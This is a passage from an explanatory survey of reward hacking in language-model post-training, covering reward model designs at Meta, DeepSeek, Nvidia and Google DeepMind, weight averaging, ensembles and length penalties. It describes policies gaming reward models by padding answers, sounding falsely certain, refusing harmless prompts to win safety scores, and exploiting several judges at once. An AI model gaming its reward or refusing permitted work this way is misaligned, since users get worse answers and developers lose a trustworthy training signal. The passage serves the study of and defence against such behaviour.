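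DeepSeek trained its two reward models differently. For helpfulness, it used preference pairs and asked its own DeepSeek-V3 model four times which answer was better, with the answers in random order each time. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and trained the reward model on one answer at a time. This teaches the model directly whether an answer is safe, whereas a model trained only to rank pairs may learn that one unsafe answer is less bad than another. That could happen with the 35 percent of Meta's safety pairs in which both answers were unsafe.

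Meta and DeepSeek chose a reward model based on the goal that mattered for the prompt. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) instead chooses the one most likely to judge a particular pair of answers correctly. Wu and Lu argue that relying on a single reward model makes the policy more likely to exploit that model's flaws. They also point out that no reward model is best at everything. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, for example, the model with the highest overall score does worse on factual questions than the runner-up.

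The system first uses preference data with known better answers to learn which reward models tend to be right on which kinds of pairs. During training, it represents its estimate of each reward model's performance as a probability distribution, draws a random value from each distribution, and uses the reward model with the highest value to label the pair. Reward models with uncertain estimates therefore still get chosen sometimes, and the system updates its estimates as the policy changes. Labeling each pair with one reward model takes much less computation than running all of them.

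Wu and Lu report that policies trained this way did better on benchmarks than policies trained with any single reward model or with several combined. The benchmarks test chat, mathematics and general knowledge, so the gain could come from more accurate labels without any reduction in reward hacking. If the chosen reward model scores a misleading answer too highly, no other reward model checks the label.

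### Five scores for Nemotron-4 340B

Nvidia's reward model rates each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It starts from the Nemotron-4 340B base model, with an output layer that gives five scores instead of one, and a weighted sum can combine these into a single reward. In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, Nvidia says it found this design more effective than ranking models at "disentangling real helpfulness from irrelevant artifacts", such as a preference for long but unhelpful answers. The report gives no figures on length to support this observation.

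*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data, which Nvidia also released. The data contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on each attribute, and Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed most. Annotators rated verbosity relative to what the user asked for, so two answers of the same length can have different ratings. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that repeats the question and adds an explanation is verbose.

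The reward model learns to predict these ratings directly, by minimizing the squared difference between its scores and the annotators'. A helpfulness score of 3 then means the same thing for any prompt, unlike a ranking model's score. Wang and colleagues argue that a ranking model can mistake length for quality, and they expect that a reward model trained to predict verbosity as well will distinguish the two.

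If annotators tended to rate long answers as more helpful, a reward model that accurately predicted those ratings would also score long answers higher, even if it gave verbosity a separate score. But a developer can use the verbosity score to subtract a penalty for verbosity from the reward.

Nvidia's annotators barely favored long answers. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, compared with 0.26 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset, and the correlation between character count and helpfulness fell from 0.20 to 0.08. Training a reward model on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings alone would also have done little to make it favor long answers. Much of what Nvidia observed may therefore come from the data rather than the five-score design.

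### How much the five scores helped

Wang and colleagues compared datasets rather than numbers of scores. They trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on several datasets and tested the results on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 percent. The one trained on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes, scored 66.1 percent, so having five scores was not enough to make a good reward model.

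Four months after the Nemotron-4 report, Nvidia published a more direct test in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five attributes and another only on helpfulness, starting both from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 percent on RewardBench, and the five-attribute model scored 92.4 percent. The five-attribute model did better on the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, with 85.5 percent against 84.2. These gaps are small enough to be chance, and they are not evidence that using five scores is generally better.

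The same study compared rating with ranking, using new preference labels for the HelpSteer2 answers. The best ranking model trained from scratch scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, almost the same as the helpfulness-only rating model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice matters little as long as training accounts for how strongly annotators preferred an answer. But RewardBench does not isolate the effect of length, so a ranking model could match the rating model's accuracy and still be easier to exploit with long answers.

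The length of the trained policies' answers gives some indirect evidence. In the first study, Nvidia used PPO to train a policy on a weighted sum of three of the five scores, and its average answer on a chat benchmark fell from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. In the second study, Nvidia used a ranking model with one score, and the average rose from 1,729 characters to 1,843 with PPO and 2,200 with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. This fits Nvidia's observation about length, but the two studies also used different starting models and training settings. The longer answers may also have been better, since the REINFORCE policy did much better on a benchmark that corrects for length.

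### Exploiting one score at a time

Separate scores can keep a strength in one quality from hiding a weakness in another, but how well this works depends on how the developer combines them. Meta's rule ignores helpfulness on tagged prompts, so a harmful answer doesn't score higher for being detailed. A weighted sum gives less protection because a high score for one attribute can make up for a low score for another.

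Nvidia's own weights illustrate this. To test its 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, it searched for the weights that gave the best results and arrived at the following sum:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

If a policy trained on this reward padded an answer and raised its verbosity by three points, it would lose 1.2, more than it would gain from one more point of correctness, so padding would rarely raise the reward. But the policy could gain 0.8, as much as from a point of correctness, by cutting verbosity two points, so it could leave out useful explanations. It could also gain 1.1 by raising complexity two points, which in Nvidia's guidelines means using more technical vocabulary.

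For both DPO and PPO, Nvidia used only the helpfulness, correctness and coherence terms of this sum, with the same weights, and dropped complexity and verbosity. This removed the direct reward for technical vocabulary, but also the penalty for padding. If padding raised the predicted helpfulness by half a point, the reward would rise by 0.33. Any protection against long answers in these experiments therefore had to come from the accuracy of the three remaining scores.

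The remaining scores are not independent either. In the HelpSteer2 data, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the two ratings mostly measure the same thing. The reward model also derives all five scores from the same internal representation of the answer. A confident but false answer that scores high on correctness will probably score high on helpfulness too. Meta's two reward models are separate networks, but they started from chat models of the same family and shared some training data, so they could also make some of the same mistakes.

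Nvidia's reward gave correctness a large weight, yet the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56 after PPO. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions and that the policy drifted in a way that made it worse at answering them. They don't report how the correctness score changed during training, so it is unclear whether the policy exploited that score.

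The obvious way to exploit a safety score is to refuse. On a harmless prompt that Meta had tagged by mistake, a polite refusal could score 0.95 for safety, and its lack of helpfulness would not count. Touvron and colleagues found that false refusals became more common as they added safety data. These remained rare on the helpfulness test set, at about 0.05 percent of answers, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The average helpfulness score did not fall as the safety data increased, although Meta measured it with its own helpfulness reward model. The researchers attribute the false refusals to words that often occur in unsafe answers, such as "bomb", and do not describe them as reward hacking.

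## Averaged and larger reward models

Meta's two reward models for Llama 2 judged different qualities. A developer can also train an ensemble, a group of reward models that judge the same quality, and average their scores. In the earlier example of five answers, the overrated answer B scored 8 and the best answer, A, scored 6. If one of five reward models made those errors and the other four scored both answers correctly, the average scores would be 6.4 for B and 6.8 for A, and rejection sampling would keep A.

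Scoring an answer with an ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much memory and computation as scoring it with one. Meta and Google DeepMind report averaging the parameters of their reward models instead, which leaves one model to run. For Gemma 2, Google DeepMind used a single reward model much larger than the policy.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced this approach to reward models in *WARM*, short for "weight averaged reward models". They wanted to reduce reward hacking, which they trace to two problems: the policy's answers drift away from the preference data, and the preferences themselves are inconsistent. The method has three steps:

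1. Start several reward models from the same pretrained language model, with the same output layer.
2. Train each of them on the same preference pairs, but in a different order and with slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. The starting point can also vary a little, by using checkpoints from different moments in one SFT run.
3. Average the resulting models parameter by parameter.

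If φ₁ to φ_M are the parameters of the M trained models, the averaged model has the parameters

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

An ensemble of M reward models scores an answer y to a prompt x as [r(x, y; φ₁) + … + r(x, y; φ_M)] / M, which takes M separate calculations. WARM needs only one, because it uses the score r(x, y; φ_WARM).

Averaging two neural networks trained from scratch usually produces a useless model, because the networks represent what they have learned differently. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough to be combined. Ramé and colleagues found that an averaged reward model's accuracy was at least as high as the mean accuracy of the originals, a property known as linear mode connectivity. They tested pairs of reward models on 92,000 comparisons between summaries written by policies that had not supplied the training data. The averaged models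 beat the originals and did about as well as ensembles of the same two models. The differences were small, with all accuracies between roughly 75.8 and 76.5 percent.

The models also have to differ from each other. Averaging two checkpoints from a single training run improved accuracy less, because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar to add much.

### Why an error from one training run should fade

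Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer network to explain how averaging reward models' scores differs from averaging their parameters. The first layer detects a feature of the answer, and the second sets how much that feature counts. Suppose one of two reward models has learned to reward semicolons from a few mislabeled pairs. Its detector and weight are both 1, so the feature adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the score. In the other model both are 0. Averaging the two scores gives 0.5. Averaging the parameters gives a detector of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, so the feature adds only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

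When many models are combined, a feature learned in a fraction p of the training runs has an influence of p in an ensemble and p² in a two-layer weight-averaged model. The researchers expect the influence to shrink to p^L in a weight-averaged network with L layers. The table applies the two-layer formula to hypothetical values of p.

| Feature | Share of runs that learn it | Influence when averaging scores | Influence when averaging parameters |
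|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Semicolons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Length | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Semicolons have 1/9 of the influence of factual accuracy in the ensemble and 1/81 in the weight-averaged model. Because every run learns to reward length, its influence instead rises, from 1.11 times that of factual accuracy in the ensemble to 1.23 times in the weight-averaged model. The argument for weight averaging therefore implies that it preserves any bias the models share and can make that bias slightly more important.

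Ramé and colleagues tested the prediction about rare errors by swapping the labels on 25 percent of the training pairs. A reward model can fit a swapped pair only by memorizing it. The weight-averaged models reproduced the wrong labels less often than the ensembles. They were also up to about two percentage points more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies.

Real preference data contain many such contradictions. Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 72.6 percent between annotators for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. But random swaps imitate careless mistakes, not a consistent preference for longer or more polite answers, which a reward model can learn without memorizing individual pairs.

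### The summarization experiments

The main experiments used a standard task, summarizing Reddit posts. Ramé and colleagues trained ten small reward models, ranked them by accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries, and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. A large language model, instead of human annotators, labelled the preference pairs and later compared the trained policies' summaries. The researchers also tracked a control score from a larger, separately pretrained reward model to see when the policy was exploiting the smaller ones.

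When they trained policies with reinforcement learning, the control score rose and then collapsed, as in the gold and proxy experiment. It stayed high for longer when they averaged more reward models. The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps on the average of six. The automatic judge preferred its summaries to those of the SFT model in 99.8 percent of comparisons. It also preferred them in 79.4 percent of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the most accurate of the ten individual reward models.

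Averaging all ten reward models delayed the collapse further but did not improve the policy's peak performance. Ramé and colleagues suspect the last four models were too inaccurate to help. Weight averaging also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than the single reward model needed, so the policy could move further from its starting point before its summaries got worse.

These measurements are good evidence that weight averaging can postpone overoptimization, but weaker evidence that it beats an ensemble. To save computation, the researchers tested ensembles of only two reward models. Policies trained with such an ensemble began exploiting it early and reached lower control scores than policies trained with a weight average of two. The results don't show how an ensemble of six would have compared with the average of six.

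The choice of judge also limits what the 79.4 percent can show. The same language model labelled the training pairs and compared the final summaries, so the reward models could learn its biases and the policy could exploit them without losing comparisons. If the judge favoured long summaries, for example, a policy that padded its summaries might win more often. The experiment can reveal reward hacking only where the reward models' preferences differ from the judge's, so it provides little evidence about flaws that human readers would notice but the judge would not.

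### What the Llama 3 and Gemma reports say

For Llama 3, Meta averaged models at the reward model, SFT and DPO stages, using runs with different data versions or training settings. Meta did not connect this with reward hacking or compare the averaged models with the originals, but WARM makes it reasonable to infer a connection. In that paper, Ramé and colleagues suggest averaging reward models trained on different datasets, though they had not tried it. They also regard averaging DPO policies as theoretically equivalent to averaging reward models, because each DPO policy defines its own implicit reward.

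Google DeepMind averaged policies for Gemma 2 but did not report averaging reward models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* cites WARM and describes averaging the parameters of several reward models trained on human feedback. Google DeepMind used the averaged model alongside verifiable rewards, and describes the reinforcement learning phase as based on "improved versions" of WARM and two related methods, BOND and WARP.

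Best-of-N selection takes a lot of compute because it samples and scores N answers for every user. BOND (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) instead shifts the policy's distribution of answers toward that of best-of-N winners, so that one sample is enough. It measures the remaining distance with the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted sum of the KL divergence in both directions. One direction penalizes the policy for missing answers that best-of-N would pick, and the other for writing answers that best-of-N would rarely pick. The reference point also moves during training, which reduces the compute the method needs. Sessa and colleagues report that Gemma policies trained with BOND scored better on benchmarks than those trained with other RLHF algorithms.

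*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages policies instead of reward models, at three points. It first replaces the fixed reference model in the KL penalty with a running average of the policy, which moves 1 percent of the way toward the current policy at each step. It then merges several separately trained policies by combining the changes training made to each. Finally, it moves the merged policy part of the way back toward its starting point, setting its parameters to (1 − η) × start + η × merged, with η between 0 and 1. The result becomes the starting point for another round.

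Both methods could affect how far a policy exploits the reward model's errors, but neither corrects them. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so an answer gains nothing from being overrated by a large margin instead of a small one. In the WARM experiments, selecting from up to 1,000 summaries kept improving the results, while policies trained with reinforcement learning eventually collapsed. However, selecting the best of 1,000 moves only about 6 units of KL divergence from the original policy, and some reinforcement learning runs moved hundreds. BOND can also move further from the original policy than a single best-of-N selection because its reference point moves.

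Ramé and colleagues list reward hacking among the problems they want WARP to address, along with forgetting and less varied answers. They measure success partly by the reward model's score for a policy at a given KL divergence. A policy that had found an efficient way to exploit the reward model would also do well on that measure. They also report that WARP improved the quality of Gemma policies, which is more relevant, though a better policy may still exploit some of the reward model's flaws.

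Google DeepMind does not explain how it improved the three methods for Gemma 3, how many reward models it averaged, or whether it chose weight averaging to prevent reward hacking. Its published ablations, tests that change one part of a system at a time, cover the architecture, the vision encoder and the size of the teacher model used in pretraining, but not the reinforcement learning phase. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 1338 in Chatbot Arena, where people choose between anonymous answers, compared with 1220 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. But Gemma 3 also had new training data, a new architecture and new kinds of reward, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from averaging.

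The evidence that weight averaging reduces reward hacking comes from *WARM*, and neither the Llama 3 nor the Gemma 3 report adds to it. *WARM* tested small reward models on one summarization task. A chat model answers a far wider range of prompts, which gives it more ways to exploit its reward.

Google DeepMind published even less about Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the post-training approach as "similar" to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report does not mention reward models, WARM, WARP or BOND. Six of the seven people who wrote *WARM* are among Gemma 4's core contributors, so Google DeepMind may well have used weight averaging again, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

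### Larger reward models

A reward model "an order of magnitude" larger than the largest Gemma 2 model, which has 27 billion parameters, would have about 270 billion. Running it takes roughly as much compute as running an ensemble of ten reward models the size of the policy, so a developer with limited compute has to choose between one large model and many small ones. Weight averaging avoids this choice because the average of ten large models takes no more compute to run than one of them. All ten must still be trained, but developers often train several versions anyway to find good settings.

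The gold and proxy experiment is still the best evidence for choosing a larger reward model. The proxy's size affected the results there, while the policy's size made little difference, so the reward model's absolute size probably matters more than its tenfold ratio to the policy. But even the largest proxy was far smaller than a reward model for Gemma 2 would have been, so the size of the benefit at that scale is uncertain.

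The WARM experiments allow a rough comparison between size and averaging. The larger control model agreed with the labels on 80.1 percent of the unfamiliar pairs, while averages of the smaller models stayed below about 77 percent, however many the researchers included. The control model's separate pretraining may have contributed to its higher accuracy. The researchers did not train a policy on it, so they could not show whether it was also harder to exploit.

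*UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes another way to merge parts of a reward model, also describes reward hacking as most likely when the reward model is too small or has too little training data. A larger model can represent human preferences in more detail, which reduces errors that arise because the reward model is too simple. Size helps much less with errors in the preference data, such as annotators consistently favoring confident answers, because a larger model can represent those more closely too.

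### Errors that every reward model shares

The main objection to combining reward models is that they often make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's errors have a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error across M models is then

ρ + (1 − ρ) / M

If the errors are unrelated, ten models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.1. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce it only to 0.55, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. In the extreme case, every reward model gives the padded answer F from the earlier example a 9 although its true quality is 2, so the average is also 9. The formula describes an ensemble, but a weight-averaged model that behaves like one has the same limit.

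Ramé and colleagues accept this objection. They write that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the weight-averaged model will probably do so too. Reward models for weight averaging are especially likely to share errors, because they must start from the same pretrained model for their parameters to be averaged, and they usually learn from the same set of preferences. An ensemble can combine reward models from different model families and lower the reward when they disagree.

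*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data, comparing reward models that differed only in fine-tuning with ones that also differed in pretraining. Its subtitle says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", and the paper describes several real cases that they failed to prevent. Coste and colleagues had earlier reported more optimistic results, but they used synthetic preference labels. WARM also relied on labels from a language model, which is a reason for caution about its results.

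*Helping or Herding?* groups weight averaging with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning. Disagreement among such members can reveal that the preference data were too limited to settle a question, but not that all the models inherited the same weakness from pretraining. For example, if the pretrained model cannot distinguish correct citations from invented ones, every reward model built on it may give both the same score.

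Some ensembles need fewer resources but have a similar problem. *UMM-RM* describes one design in which all the reward models share a single network and differ only in their output layers, and another in which each has its own small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter. According to the research it cites, the adapters worked better against reward hacking. One explanation is that models with separate adapters can differ more from each other, because they don't all have to work from the same representation of the answer.

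A policy can also learn to exploit several judges at once. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a policy on the combined judgment of several language models after it had learned to exploit a single one. They hoped that the judges, which were not trained reward models, would each have different weaknesses. The reward became smoother, and the policy at first got better at the school maths problems in GSM8K. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while the policy solved fewer problems correctly, as had happened with one judge. The researchers concluded that the policy had found strategies that worked on all the judges.

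## Length, stock phrases and other surface features that raise the score

Averaging reward models does not remove biases they share, and many of the known biases involve surface features of an answer, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. These features are easy to spot in a model's answers, but it takes more evidence to show that a reward model caused them.

### Emojis and apologies in Llama 3's data

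Language models generated most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data. In the early training rounds, Meta found that this data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, so it wrote rules to remove or edit those examples. The tone was also too apologetic, so Meta identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and adjusted how often they appeared.

Meta doesn't name a cause. The reward model is a plausible one, because rejection sampling kept only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so even a slight preference for exclamation marks would affect a lot of data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes biases in other reward models toward exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", and toward bold text, and *BiasReducer* (2026) describes one toward emojis. But Llama 3 could also have learned the habit from its first fine-tuning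 examples and passed it on from round to round. The apologies may have come from training the model to refuse unsafe requests politely. Meta gives no figures and doesn't link its observation to reward hacking.

The rules changed the data but not the reward. If the reward model did favor emojis, it would have kept selecting them in the next round, and the rules would have been needed again. Such rules also work only on patterns that somebody has noticed.

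Meta also used the reward model to judge the quality of the fine-tuning data, and compared its scores with ratings by Llama 3 itself. An example counted as high quality under the reward model if its score was in the top quarter, and under Llama 3 if it got full marks, on a three-point scale for general English (covering accuracy, instruction following and tone) or a two-point scale for code. Meta reports that the two methods often gave different results, but doesn't give a figure.

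Some disagreement between the two tests was unavoidable, because the reward model could pass only 25 percent of the examples. If Llama 3 gave full marks to 60 percent, for instance, the tests would disagree on at least 35 percent. So the disagreement doesn't show that the reward model was responding to surface features. Meta kept every example that passed either test, because this found the largest share of the good examples in an internal test set. But an answer that the reward model overrated for its style would get through even if Llama 3 had marked it down.

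### How longer answers come to score higher

Length becomes exploitable in three steps, starting with the preference data. In *Rufus-Air*, a post-training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the length of answers in three public preference datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred answers (average tokens) | Rejected answers (average tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 1,055 | 624 | 69% |
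| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 | 18% |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 | 8% |

Preferred answers were longer in all three. They probably often deserved to win, since a longer answer can cover more of the question. *BiasReducer* therefore tests reward models on Arena pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will get these pairs wrong.

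The reward model then learns this pattern. Suppose that annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, and that the two typically differ by 100 tokens. The ranking loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches that rate, so the reward model learns to score the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. This gap accurately reflects the annotators' choices. But if the reward model extends the same trend to an answer that is 1,000 tokens longer, it adds 4.1 points and predicts that annotators would choose that answer 98 percent of the time, although they never compared such a pair.

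When length raises the score, the policy learns to write longer answers. Many recent models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are equally good, the longest ones score above average, so answers get longer with each update. The same can happen with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Answers to a simple question soon stop improving, but they can keep getting longer until they reach the developer's maximum length.

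Answers can also get longer for other reasons. Llama 3's preference data had longer answers than Llama 2's, which Meta took as a sign of more complex tasks. Chang and colleagues saw Rufus-Air's final answers get longer, without a matching gain in usefulness, during SFT and during training on rewards for correct outcomes. They had not yet used a reward model to train the policy. Growing length alone is therefore weak evidence that a policy is exploiting its reward model.

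### A reward model that writes out its judgment

Nvidia had given verbosity its own score in Nemotron-4 340B's reward model. For Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, it used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score, built from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Given a conversation and two possible answers, the reward model discusses each answer's strengths and weaknesses and rates its helpfulness from 1 to 5. It then ranks the pair on a scale from 1, if the first answer is far better, to 6, if the second is.

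Nvidia trained the reward model itself with GRPO. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), each judgment earned the following reward:

reward = −10 × (format error) − |error in first helpfulness score| − |error in second helpfulness score| − |error in ranking|

For example, the preference data might give two answers helpfulness scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2. If the model predicts 4, 3 and 3, it gets 0 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. A perfect judgment gets 0. Nvidia also showed the model each pair in both orders so it would not learn to favor the first answer.

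Nvidia chose this design because earlier research found that generative reward models generalize better than ranking models, which should reduce the risk of reward hacking. Nvidia shows that the model's accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal test set rose during training, but it doesn't compare how easily a policy can exploit the two kinds of reward model. Like Nemotron-4's reward model, this one learns any preference for length in its annotators' ratings. Part of its data came from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3, where preferred answers tend to be longer.

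### Length control in Nemotron 3 Nano

During RLHF, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one with the next, which took 16. An answer's base reward was the average of its scores from its two comparisons, with the ranking used to break ties.

Training on the base reward alone could make responses grow rapidly. Nvidia describes this as "different from reward hacking" because most of the growth was in the reasoning that the policy writes before its final answer, and the reward model was never given that reasoning. The argument is sound for the reasoning, since the reward model couldn't reward the length of text it wasn't given. But the final answers may have grown too, and Nvidia doesn't say by how much. Nvidia then penalized the length of both the reasoning and the final answers.

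For each group of 16, Nvidia gave every answer a weight between 0 and 1:

w = 1 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

It calculated one weight for the reasoning and another for the final answer, subtracted the group's average from each, and added the results to the base reward:

reward = base reward + 0.5 × (centered reasoning weight) + 0.5 × (centered answer weight)

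The table applies the answer part of this formula to an invented group of five.

| Answer length (tokens) | Base reward | Length adjustment | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.00 | +0.25 | 3.25 |
| 300 | 4.00 | +0.125 | 4.125 |
| 400 | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| 500 | 3.00 | −0.125 | 2.875 |
| 600 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 4.00 |

The longest answer has the highest base reward, but the 300-token answer has the highest final reward. The poor 200-token answer gains a little and still scores below both. Nvidia also gave a bonus of 0.5 to the shortest answer in a group, and the same bonus for the shortest reasoning, but only if the base reward was in the top fifth. The 200-token answer in the example would not qualify.

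Because the adjustment compares answers to the same prompt, it doesn't penalize the whole group when a difficult question needs a long answer. However, only relative length counts. If the five answers ranged from 590 to 600 tokens, the shortest would still gain half a point on the longest, the same as for the 400-token difference in the table. The adjustment therefore keeps favoring shorter answers however short they become, and only the base reward counteracts it.

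Nvidia reports that verbosity fell by 30 percent during training "without sacrificing accuracy". It doesn't say whether this figure covers the reasoning, the final answers or both, and it gives no benchmark scores for a run without length control. The result suggests that the method shortens responses, but it is weak evidence of whether the policy had been exploiting the reward model.

### Later Nemotron models

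Nvidia kept this approach in several later models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the same length adjustment and conciseness bonus. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained its generative reward model to follow written principles, which let the company steer the policy on subjects such as safety and the model's identity.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies became larger and more capable, Nvidia saw "an increasing tendency for them to exploit weaknesses in the reward model", especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Generative reward models helped, but "substantial failure cases still remain". Nvidia responded by building a new reward model from Ultra itself and training it on more data. The report gives no figures and doesn't describe the failures, so readers can't tell whether they involved length, style or something else.

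This observation partly conflicts with the gold and proxy experiment, in which a larger policy did not overoptimize more. The policies in that experiment had at most 6 billion parameters and did not write out their reasoning, so the result may not hold for a model like Ultra. Both indicate that a stronger reward model helps. Nvidia also used a generative reward model to choose among answers for Ultra's SFT data, so its preferences could shape the policy before reinforcement learning began.

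In October 2026, Nvidia switched to judging every answer against one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 instead of against the policy's other answers (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). Comparing with a fixed answer can reveal that all the policy's answers are getting longer together, which comparing them with each other can't. The reward model might still prefer the longer answer. Nvidia doesn't present the change as a defence against reward hacking.

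Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a small model for voice assistants released in November 2026, is the clearest case of final answers getting longer. Nvidia trained it from a Gemma 4 model, using verifiable rewards and a generative reward model together. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports a "considerable increase in verbosity" in both the reasoning and the final answers. The explanation for Nano doesn't apply to the final answers, because the reward model did read those. But the verifiable rewards may also have contributed, and Nvidia doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of reward.

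Nvidia strengthened the relative length penalties and stopped using overlong filtering on the tasks without a reward model. This filter excludes from training any answer cut off at the maximum length. Without it, an unfinished answer usually counts as a failure, which discourages overly long answers. Nvidia then alternated between stricter and looser settings because this improved accuracy while keeping answers fairly short, which suggests that a constant strict penalty reduced accuracy.

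The finished model scored 82.5 on Nvidia's own brevity benchmark, compared with 80.0 for the original Gemma 4 model. The benchmark averages answer quality and conciseness, so a model can't do well just by saying very little.

### Rufus-Air's reward model and prompts

Chang and colleagues built Rufus-Air from the open-weight base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base. They put the stages with the most reliable rewards first and RLHF last, to limit how long the policy trained on a reward it could exploit. For RLHF they used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model that gives each answer a single score.

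Chang and colleagues reduced the scores of overlong answers with a linear length penalty, but only if the original score was positive. The penalty therefore stops good answers from gaining by padding, but not bad ones. They don't report how steep the penalty was or at what length it began, so other developers can't reproduce it exactly.

Chang and colleagues also chose prompts to suit the reward model. HelpSteer3 had more varied tasks, but the reward model could not score answers to its prompts consistently. In a trial run on HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable for the same reason. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made coding and instruction following worse, so they removed examples with missing or defective answers and trained on the remaining 75,815 prompts.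 They give no figures for these trials.

In the HelpSteer3 trial, the reward went up and some abilities went down. This looks like reward hacking, but an unreliable reward could produce the same result without any exploitation, because training on random errors also pushes the policy in useless directions. The remedy in both cases is not to use the reward model on prompts it can't score reliably.

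RLHF raised Rufus-Air's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark with an automatic judge, from 83.1 to 89.1 percent, and its win rate in creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0 percent. Scores on the three mathematics and instruction-following tests the team tracked during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. These results make serious damage unlikely, but the judge may score some of the same stylistic features highly as the reward model does. Chang and colleagues published no run without the length penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

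### Penalties that correct too much or move the problem

A length penalty assumes that the reward model favors long answers, which is not always true. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the one used for Rufus-Air. For each school maths problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 to 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should score the padded answer above the wrong one as often as it does the shorter correct answer.

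All five reward models failed this test. The oldest favored padding, while several newer ones penalized it, sometimes so much that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. If Rufus-Air's reward model is one of these newer models, an added length penalty would strengthen its existing bias against long answers, at least on maths problems.

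Results may differ on chat prompts. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used another of the five reward models to train policies on prompts from Chatbot Arena, and found substantial length bias in a comparison run that omitted the paper's length correction. A reward model may score padded calculations lower but padded advice or essays higher, so a single length penalty is unlikely to suit every kind of prompt.

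Fein and colleagues also found that a single stock phrase could change how reward models ranked answers. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

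They corrected the length bias inside the reward model instead of adding a penalty. They averaged the model's internal representations of padded answers and of short answers separately, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They then removed that component from the representations before the model calculated its score. This narrowed the score gap between padded and short answers without lowering accuracy on the short ones. The same method helped with hedging but not with flattery, which did not correspond to one simple direction.

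The two biases can interact during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a Skywork reward model with this penalty:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

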